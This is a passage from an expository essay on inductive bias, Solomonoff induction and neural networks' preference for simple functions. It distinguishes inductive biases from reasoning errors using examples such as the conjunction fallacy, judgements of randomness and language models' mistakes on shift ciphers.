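The error at each step is at most 2, so the total over a 256-bit sequence is at most 512. An excess of 0.01 bits over a whole sequence would be a very good fit, but even then the last row guarantees nothing. With a constant of 200 bits, the factor would be about $10^{120}$.

The constant matters more for a trained network because the network has to learn each hypothesis from examples. An ideal learner represents a hypothesis perfectly even when its prior weight is low, and data can raise that weight. For a network, a weight a million times smaller means a million times fewer training examples, and mistakes on those examples barely affect the training loss. The constant has a similar effect in Levin search, where ten extra bits multiply the running time by 1,024.

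The factor $4^c$ is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. The worst case occurs only if the network's errors are concentrated on the sources that become more common. Li and Teng prove that this can happen for single sources, but they do not show that ordinary training produces it or that typical pairs of machines come near the limit.

Designers can reduce the factor by changing the training data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data comes from the test distribution, the factor $4^c$ becomes $1/\lambda$. Giving a rare family of tasks one per cent of the data therefore reduces the factor to 100. With half the data from $U$ and half from $V$, the factor is 2 for a test on either machine. Averaging over machines adds no new priors for an ideal learner, as Young proved, but it can make a large difference to a network that learns from samples.

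Li and Teng's theory also covers networks trained on a finite number of sequences, but only if the test sequences are as long as the training sequences. It therefore does not apply to the transformers' failure at 1,024 symbols.

### Whether networks prefer simple functions

Histograms can approximate any function, just as neural networks can, so Ebtekar and colleagues call this ability a familiar but misleading explanation for the networks' success. If a network can fit its training data in many ways, its success on new data depends on which of those fits training tends to produce.

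One way to measure the bias of the architecture alone is to set a network's parameters at random and see which function it computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which Ebtekar and colleagues cite as an indication that networks are biased towards simplicity. Each network gave a yes or no answer for every combination of a few input bits. Functions whose table of answers compresses well came up much more often than others, and these frequencies also helped to predict which functions ordinary training would find.

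Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated blocks. Repetitive tables have short programs, but so do some tables that are not repetitive, such as one filled with the binary digits of $\pi$, which the compressor cannot shorten. The experiment therefore supports a preference for repetitive functions, but it is an assumption that this preference extends to other functions with short programs.

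Ebtekar and colleagues describe a possible cause that Buzaglo and colleagues studied in 2024. Buzaglo's group proved that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings. For example, suppose every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is 0, the neuron has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations without changing the function. In Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation, short programs gain weight in the same way, because the bits they leave unused can take any value.

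Simplicity here means a small number of neurons. Small networks can directly represent small circuits, which are related to programs, but a circuit has no loops and so cannot reuse its parts as a program can. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods. Jacot (2026) related the size of a network's parameters, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function, but Ebtekar and colleagues similarly caution that training may not minimise that quantity.

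Another approach is to measure the parameters during training. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* does this for networks whose weights have only two possible values. The study trained each architecture 200 times to recognise handwritten digits and compared the complexity of the weights with the training loss. The complexity measure is based on the output frequencies of small Turing machines, so it depends on the choice of model discussed in the second section. It also applies to the weights rather than the function the network computes. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the pattern of weights but not the function.

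Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly that both neural networks and real data are biased towards low complexity. They reported that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models favoured low-complexity sequences even with random parameters. They stated their argument in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, but compression gives only an upper limit on it, and that limit depends on the language in which the compressed file is written. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the observations but ask what the complexity is low relative to. Their answer is the regret theorem with background knowledge, which treats a trained network's parameters as part of that knowledge.

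*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* proves a mathematical connection between two measures of a model's simplicity, program length and the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters.

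Let $L_n$ be the average loss per observation of the best parameter setting on $n$ independent observations $X^n$ from one source. Leaving out a smaller term in $\log\log n$, the theorem states that

$$\log\frac{1}{M(X^n)} \le n L_n + \lambda\log n + \text{constant}.$$

A coin with an unknown bias has one parameter, so $\lambda = 1/2$, which agrees with the half logarithm in the section on prediction. With a million observations and $\lambda = 50$, the second term is about 1,000 bits.

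The proof constructs one program that chooses parameters at random and generates data from them. The program specifies the parameters more precisely as the sequence gets longer, so the same program works for every $n$. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of those of a Bayesian who averages over all parameter settings. Since $M$ includes this program, $M$'s predictions are at most a constant number of bits worse than that Bayesian's. The constant covers the description of the model and depends on the reference machine.

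The theorem therefore limits the loss of a Solomonoff learner that competes with such a model, but it does not show that the model itself favours short programs. The theorem also concerns Bayesian averaging with probabilities that never get too close to zero, whereas engineers usually train a network by adjusting a single set of parameters.

### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

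Wan and Mei (2025) and Young and Witbrock (2025) treat language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues consider current models among the most practical approximations so far. The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A predictor with low log loss gives a short code for the data, and the shortest possible code, up to a constant, is a program on a universal machine.

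But every prior corresponds to some code, so good compression, measured as low loss on text, cannot alone show that language models weight hypotheses by $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection, granting that a Solomonoff learner would exploit statistical regularities but arguing that any sufficiently general predictor would too.

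Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues note that large pretrained models compress data well, but that standard compression programs do better when the compressed file must include the model's parameters. A language model therefore provides a short description of a text only for someone who already has the model.

Young objects that the comparison also leaves out training. A Solomonoff learner predicts one sequence, while a language model learns from a large collection of separate ones. Joining these into one long sequence might add information through their order. If the texts were sorted alphabetically, for example, the learner would also learn the sorting. Young's hierarchical version of the Solomonoff learner avoids this problem.

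A test by Falck and colleagues, reported by Genewein and colleagues, also gives direct evidence that language models depart from Bayesian prediction of any kind. The test uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. If a Bayesian gives the next toss a 70 per cent chance of heads, their forecast for the toss after it must also be 70 per cent, on average over the possible results of the next toss. Otherwise the forecasts would drift without any new information. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models at the time systematically violated this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the lowest possible training loss, which real networks do not reach.

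Testing the more specific claim would require sequences that have short programs but no obvious statistical pattern. One example is the output of 48 applications of rule 30, which the models of Finzi and colleagues failed to predict. A Solomonoff learner would soon predict it if the learner's reference machine had a short program for the rule. However, Finzi and colleagues trained models on one rule at a time, and a large model that can write and run code might recognise the rule and calculate the answer.

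## How an inductive bias differs from a systematic reasoning error

A network that fails to predict the cellular automaton rule 30 may favor another continuation that fits the data, or it may make mistakes in the calculation. People call both failures bias, and statisticians also use the word for an average error in one direction. A better prior would fix a poor preference but not mistakes in reasoning.

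### Three meanings of bias

Learners with different inductive biases can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose someone draws three balls from an urn of ten without putting them back, and all three are red. One learner knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls. Another believes that whoever filled the urn picked a chance of red at random and used it for every ball. Before the draws, both gave the first ball a 1/2 chance of being red. Now the first learner gives the next ball a 2/7 chance of being red, while the second gives it a 4/5 chance, by Laplace's rule of succession.

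A statistical bias is a property of a method of estimation. It is the difference between the method's average estimate, over many repetitions of the sampling, and the true value. Individual estimates also vary around their average, and the expected squared error combines the two:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$, and four tosses give $k$ heads. The fraction $k/4$ is an unbiased estimate of $p$. Laplace's rule gives $(k+1)/6$, which is biased towards one half.

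| True chance of heads | Squared error of $k/4$ | Bias of Laplace's rule | Squared error of Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 0.60 | 0.060 | −0.033 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 | 0.012 | −0.150 | 0.028 |

With four tosses, the expected squared error of Laplace's rule is exactly 1/36 for every coin. This is lower than the expected squared error of the fraction of heads when the probability of heads, $p$, is between about 13 and 87 per cent. Whether the bias is worth accepting therefore depends on the prior, that is, on which coins one expects to meet.

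We usually can't subtract the bias and keep the low variance, because we don't know the size of the bias and estimating it can bring the variance back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explains this in his 2007 post *Useful statistical biases*. In the coin example, the bias is $(1-2p)/6$. If we estimate it by replacing $p$ with $k/4$ and subtract the result from $(k+1)/6$, we get $k/4$, the estimate we started with.

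In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a standard of correct reasoning. In the 2006 essay *What's a bias again*, Yudkowsky limits the term to errors that come from how the human mind is built, and excludes those due to limited computing power or information that is hard to get. By this definition, Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, because he had no way to get the information, but his belief that philosophers would be the best kings was a bias if it came from a universal instinct for self-promotion. Yudkowsky denies that such errors are useful in the way a statistical bias can be. Experiments have shown the direction of many of these errors, so people can try to correct for them.

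The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines a bias as the violation of a symmetry standard, which is broad enough to cover all three meanings. Under this definition, a coin can be biased without anyone having made a mistake. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, apply Kelly's account to AI. They reject the simpler definition of bias as deviation from a standard, because it would make every crime a bias. They divide the biases of AI systems into inaccurate representation, unequal treatment and departure from an ideal process. Statistical bias mostly belongs under inaccurate representation and cognitive bias under departure from an ideal process. An inductive bias is unequal treatment of hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

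Unlike the uniform prior in the first section, every learner that generalises has to treat hypotheses unequally in this way, but that does not justify any particular preference. Waters and Honenberger point out that at least one generalisation that fits the data will be wrong about every new case, so a learner that preferred it might do worse than one that refused to guess.

### A test that does not depend on the prior

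Kelly's definition does not specify which asymmetries are errors of reasoning. One test is whether a judgement would be faulty under every prior.

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose one of three sequences and won money if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. About two-thirds chose GRGRRR over the other options, which included RGRRR. But RGRRR is the same sequence without its first letter, so any series of rolls that contains GRGRRR also contains RGRRR. The students committed what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy by rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone.

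No prior permits this judgement. Every program whose output begins with $x00$ has an output that begins with $x0$, so $M(x00) \le M(x0)$ on every reference machine. But whether a learner expects the next swan to be white after a long run of white swans depends on its prior. A prior that strongly favours a change of colour after the twentieth swan leads the learner to expect a black swan next. Most people would find that prior absurd, but the learner has not reasoned badly from it.

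A single probability rarely fails the test, because some prior usually produces it. An agent normally fails by making two judgements that no single prior can produce together, or by drawing a conclusion that contradicts the stated premises. In an example from Waters and Honenberger, a hotel concierge knows that all practising doctors have medical licences, sees that many guests have one, and concludes that these guests must be practising doctors. They are pharmaceutical researchers at a conference. The conclusion does not follow from the premises, whatever the concierge's prior. If he had concluded only that the guests were probably doctors, whether he was justified would depend on the prior. If 10 per cent of guests are doctors and 5 per cent of the others have licences, the probability that a guest with a licence is a doctor is 69 per cent. If half of the others have licences, it is 18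 per cent.

Experimenters can also find a fault without knowing anyone's prior, by asking two groups the same question. A comment below *What's a bias again* quotes an experiment about a city that took no precautions against a flood. Participants were to call the city negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24 per cent found it negligent, compared with 57 per cent of those who also knew that a flood had happened. An explicit warning against hindsight reduced the second figure only to 56 per cent. What the city could foresee does not depend on what happened later, so a difference in priors is a poor explanation for the gap. Some shift may still be reasonable, since a person unsure how to interpret the city's information could treat the flood as a clue.

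The Solomonoff prior's probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 add up to less than one. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.4, and a learner sells tickets at these prices, in dollars, that pay one dollar if the chosen bit comes next. If one of the two bits has to come next, a buyer who takes both tickets pays 90 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. The learner can avoid this loss by rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, or by counting the end of the sequence as a third outcome.

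The dogmatic agent, which never pulls the better lever because its prior predicts ruin if it does, passes the test. It calculates the value of each lever correctly from its prior and chooses the higher one. It fails because of a bad bias, not an error of inference. An agent that valued the right lever at 0.5 and the left at 0.2, but pulled the left to earn more reward, would be making a reasoning error whatever its prior.

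*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a language model's lost reward into a part due to inaccurate beliefs and a part due to poor decisions given the beliefs the model reported. On simple tasks, frontier models that reasoned before answering were perfect in both respects. As the inference got harder, inaccurate beliefs became the main source of loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often made poor decisions even on the simple tasks. Those poor decisions are reasoning errors, but an inaccurate belief may result from a prior that differs from the one behind the benchmark.

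Much of what psychologists call bias therefore passes the consistency test. Someone who claims 99 per cent certainty but is right 80 per cent of the time may still have consistent probabilities. Only the outcomes show that the person is overconfident, and with a strong enough prior, the person could discount those too.

### Shortcuts under limited time

Some sensible judgements also fail the test. A person with no time to calculate might assign a probability of 1/10 to the trillionth decimal digit of π being 7. This fails because every prior that is consistent with arithmetic assigns a probability of either zero or one, but it is hard to see what else the person should say.

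Limited time can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a person estimates an event's probability by imagining cases and counting how often the event occurs. Let the true probability be 30 per cent for A and 20 per cent for "A and B". If the person imagines ten new cases for each, "A and B" gets the higher count about 22 per cent of the time. With 100 cases for each, this falls to about 4 per cent.

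Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If each case takes one second and a wrong ranking costs ten dollars, the larger samples take three more minutes and save about $1.70 on average, so they are worthwhile only for someone whose time is worth less than about $35 an hour. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a way of thinking resource-rational if, among the methods available to the mind, it best balances expected results against the computation required. By this standard, a method that produced a wrong ranking may still be the best one to use.

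Random error of this kind cannot explain the bets on the die, because it would make people choose the longer sequence at most about half the time, and about two-thirds of them chose it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the choice to a different shortcut, which is to judge by resemblance. GRGRRR has a larger share of greens than RGRRR, so it looks more like the output of a mostly green die. Imagining more cases would not help someone who judges this way.

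This makes it hard to follow Yudkowsky in excluding errors due to limited computing power from the definition of cognitive bias. A reader of his essay asks whether there is a well-defined difference between the shape of a mind's machinery and its limited computing power. Judging by resemblance may be part of the machinery because evolution had to economise on computing. Still, if a person gets more time for the same problem, errors from small samples should shrink, while errors from judging by resemblance should persist unless the person switches to another method.

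Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that ignoring information can improve accuracy even when time is unlimited. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using the rule goes through a list of clues, such as whether the city is a capital or has a leading football team, and decides by the first one that differs between the cities. A rule that weighs every clue has to estimate many weights, and with few examples it will fit chance patterns in the data.

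This is again the tradeoff between bias and variance, which *The bias-variance tradeoff* (2011) describes as a continuum where each finer division of the data or further adjustment removes some bias but adds variance. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff and Why People Are So Bad at Predicting* (2021) connects the tradeoff to research on expert judgement that began in the 1940s. Psychologists expected experienced clinicians to do better than a statistical formula, but simple linear equations did surprisingly well against the experts.

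Take-the-best passes the test, at least as a way of ranking cities. If the order of clues is fixed and all the clues are known, it never ranks city A above B, B above C and C above A. It is better understood as an inductive bias that suits scarce or noisy data than as a reasoning error. It does not show that ignoring data is valuable in itself, since Laplace's rule used all four tosses of the coin and got its lower error from a prior. Waters and Honenberger add that a bias reduces total error only if it is the right one, and that a method with equally low variance and less bias would be preferable.

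### Judgements of randomness

People tend to say that a fair coin is more likely to produce HTTHTHHHTT than HHHHHTTTTT. This is false, since each has a probability of 1/1,024. Gauvrit and colleagues propose that people are in fact answering another question, how likely it is that a string came from a random process, given that it appeared. For a string $s$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(R\mid s) = \frac{P(s\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(s\mid R)\,P(R) + P(s\mid D)\,P(D)},$$

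where $R$ means that the source was random and $D$ that it was some deterministic process. For $P(s \mid D)$ they use algorithmic probability, estimated from the output frequencies of small Turing machines. If the two kinds of source are equally likely at the start, the probability of a random source is 0.83 for HTTHTHHHTT and 0.58 for HHHHHTTTTT. These figures imply that a random program prints the orderly string about 3.5 times as often as the other.

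The answer to this second question depends on the reference machine. Suppose a machine prints HTTHTHHHTT half the time and otherwise produces strings at the rates used for these estimates. The probability that HTTHTHHHTT came from a coin then falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the probability for HHHHHTTTTT rises to about 73 per cent. The common intuition is therefore an error if the person was answering a question about coin tosses, but an inductive bias if the question was about causes. The bets on the die are still errors under this proposal, because the payout depended on the rolls and not on what had caused a sequence.

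Gauvrit and colleagues report several findings that fit their account. In a study by Matthews, people judged whether strings of 21 symbols came from a random or a deterministic process, and a later analysis found that the strings' estimated complexity predicted their answers well. Hsu and colleagues asked people whether grids of eight black and eight white cells looked random, and found that grids that occurred more often in photographs of natural scenes seemed less random. People may therefore learn part of this bias from what they see, as a network does from its training data.

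But the same approach does not justify every intuition. Many people think that all outcomes of a random process must be equally likely. Gauvrit and colleagues argue that this is a sound view of randomness itself, which people wrongly extend to combinations of random events. The intuition is correct for one die but not for the sum of two dice. Of the 36 possible rolls, six give a 7 and only one gives a 2, so calling these sums equally likely contradicts what the person already accepts about each die.

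Complexity also affects memory. Mathy and colleagues tested this with the electronic game Simon, in which players repeat a growing series of colours. The complexity of a series predicted correct recall better than its length did. When players made mistakes, they produced series that were on average simpler than the ones they had seen.

### Language models and probable answers

Language models have made similar mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with exactly one right answer. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13 (rot-13), "stay" becomes "fgnl". They made improbable sentences by taking probable ones from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words.

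| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoding rot-13 | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| reversing the order of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| encoding in rot-13 | the input | 21% | 11% |
| translating into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4's wrong answers were sometimes fluent English. When asked to decode a sentence in a cipher with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than rot-13, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Poor spelling does not explain such errors, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of test words correctly.

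McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' theorem. The probability of an answer given the coded text is proportional to how well the text fits the answer, multiplied by how probable the answer is in general. Only one answer fits a shift cipher, so its general probability should not matter. But suppose a model estimates the fit imprecisely, giving 0.99 to the right answer and 0.001 to a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 10,000 times more common in ordinary text, it will come out about ten times as probable as the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it carried out these two steps, not that it does so internally.

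These answers fail the test because, once the shift is known, every prior that does not exclude the right answer must give it all the weight. The model's prior determines the direction of its errors, but the errors occur because the model applies the rule imprecisely. A model that applied the rule exactly could have the same prior and make no errors.

If so, accuracy should improve when a model works through the letters one by one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 had zero accuracy at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out the steps. Even then, a model may still favour familiar words. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o explained the method correctly, but when it shifted "udnler coptzh" back by three letters, it got only the second word right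 and turned the first into "ranker", an English word, instead of "rakibo". With a shift of 12, GPT-4o got 36 per cent of natural texts exactly right in one setting, compared with 20 per cent of random ones.

In *Rashid* (2026), a more recent model, GPT-5.1, had the harder task of deciphering text in which each letter stood for another, without being told the language. When the text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, it consistently guessed English. When the script was not Latin, it claimed that the cipher mapped English words or letters onto that script. Expecting English is a reasonable starting point for a model trained mostly on English, but a long enough text should overcome that expectation.

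*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher task to measure the prior directly. In the experiment, small Gemma and Llama models receive random strings of letters and have to choose which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Since the strings encode nothing, every shift fits equally well, and any stable preference must come from the model. A preference for 13, for example, would be an inductive bias, and nothing in the string could show it to be mistaken. If the same preference led the model to use 13 when instructed to use 12, that would be an error under every prior.

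### Potapov's use of "cognitive bias"

Potapov and colleagues call useful priors and search heuristics a "cognitive bias", but their meaning is closer to "heuristic". Waters and Honenberger note that Herbert Simon and others used "heuristic" for a shortcut that solves problems effectively. The difference is easy to miss because many authors since Tversky and Kahneman have used "cognitive bias" and "heuristic" interchangeably.

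The availability heuristic gives more weight to what comes to mind easily. Potapov and colleagues would count a memory that retrieves some models sooner than others as a cognitive bias in itself. Yudkowsky uses the term for the errors that such a shortcut produces, not for the heuristic itself. A designer who followed Potapov's proposal would want the quick retrieval, but would have no reason to copy the misjudgements it sometimes causes in people.

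A learner can have a poor bias in Potapov's sense without committing any fallacy. The learner with a two-bit memory, from the section on cognitive functions, is an example. Its probabilities are consistent, and they are the best available to a learner that sees only the last two bits.

### Whether the line depends on the standard of rationality

The test treats consistency with some prior as the standard of correct reasoning. A critic can object that this choice of standard determines what counts as an error. Someone who cares about speed, accuracy in a particular environment or survival may prefer a method that breaks the rules of probability. Waters and Honenberger accept that a system can depart from one ideal of reasoning because it follows another more closely. They advise stating which standard a system violates and whether the violation is undesirable in that context.

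Error management theory, from evolutionary psychology, takes the objection furthest, holding that cognitive biases may be design features because some mistakes do more harm than others. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that the theory's defenders are vague about what they mean by bias, and that the biases they defend may be only biases of behaviour. Suppose leaving a building means a loss of 1 unit and staying in a fire means a loss of 1,000. A person should leave whenever the probability of a fire is above about 0.1 per cent. Someone who leaves at every alarm, knowing that 99 in 100 are false, is behaving cautiously but has no false beliefs and breaks no rule of probability.

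Another answer is that inconsistent probabilities are worse even when judged only on accuracy. Bruno de Finetti proved that, when error is measured as squared distance from the truth, any inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent replacement that is more accurate in every possible case. For example, if a person gives A a probability of 0.3 and "A and B" a probability of 0.4, changing both to 0.35 reduces the total squared error whatever happens.

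| What happens | Error with 0.3 and 0.4 | Error with 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both occur | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| A occurs without B | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| A does not occur | 0.250 | 0.245 |

This correction requires no knowledge of A or B. No such correction exists for the learner that assigns probability 0.97 to a 1 after twenty 0s. Lowering that probability would improve the prediction if the next bit is a 0 and worsen it if the next bit is a 1, so recommending the change requires a view about which bit is more likely.

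The proof uses squared error, although similar results hold for many other reasonable measures. It also compares only the probabilities and leaves out the time needed to find and correct an inconsistency. Lieder and Griffiths could therefore accept the argument and still recommend a method that sometimes produces inconsistent judgements, if the effort of checking them would outweigh the harm from the errors.
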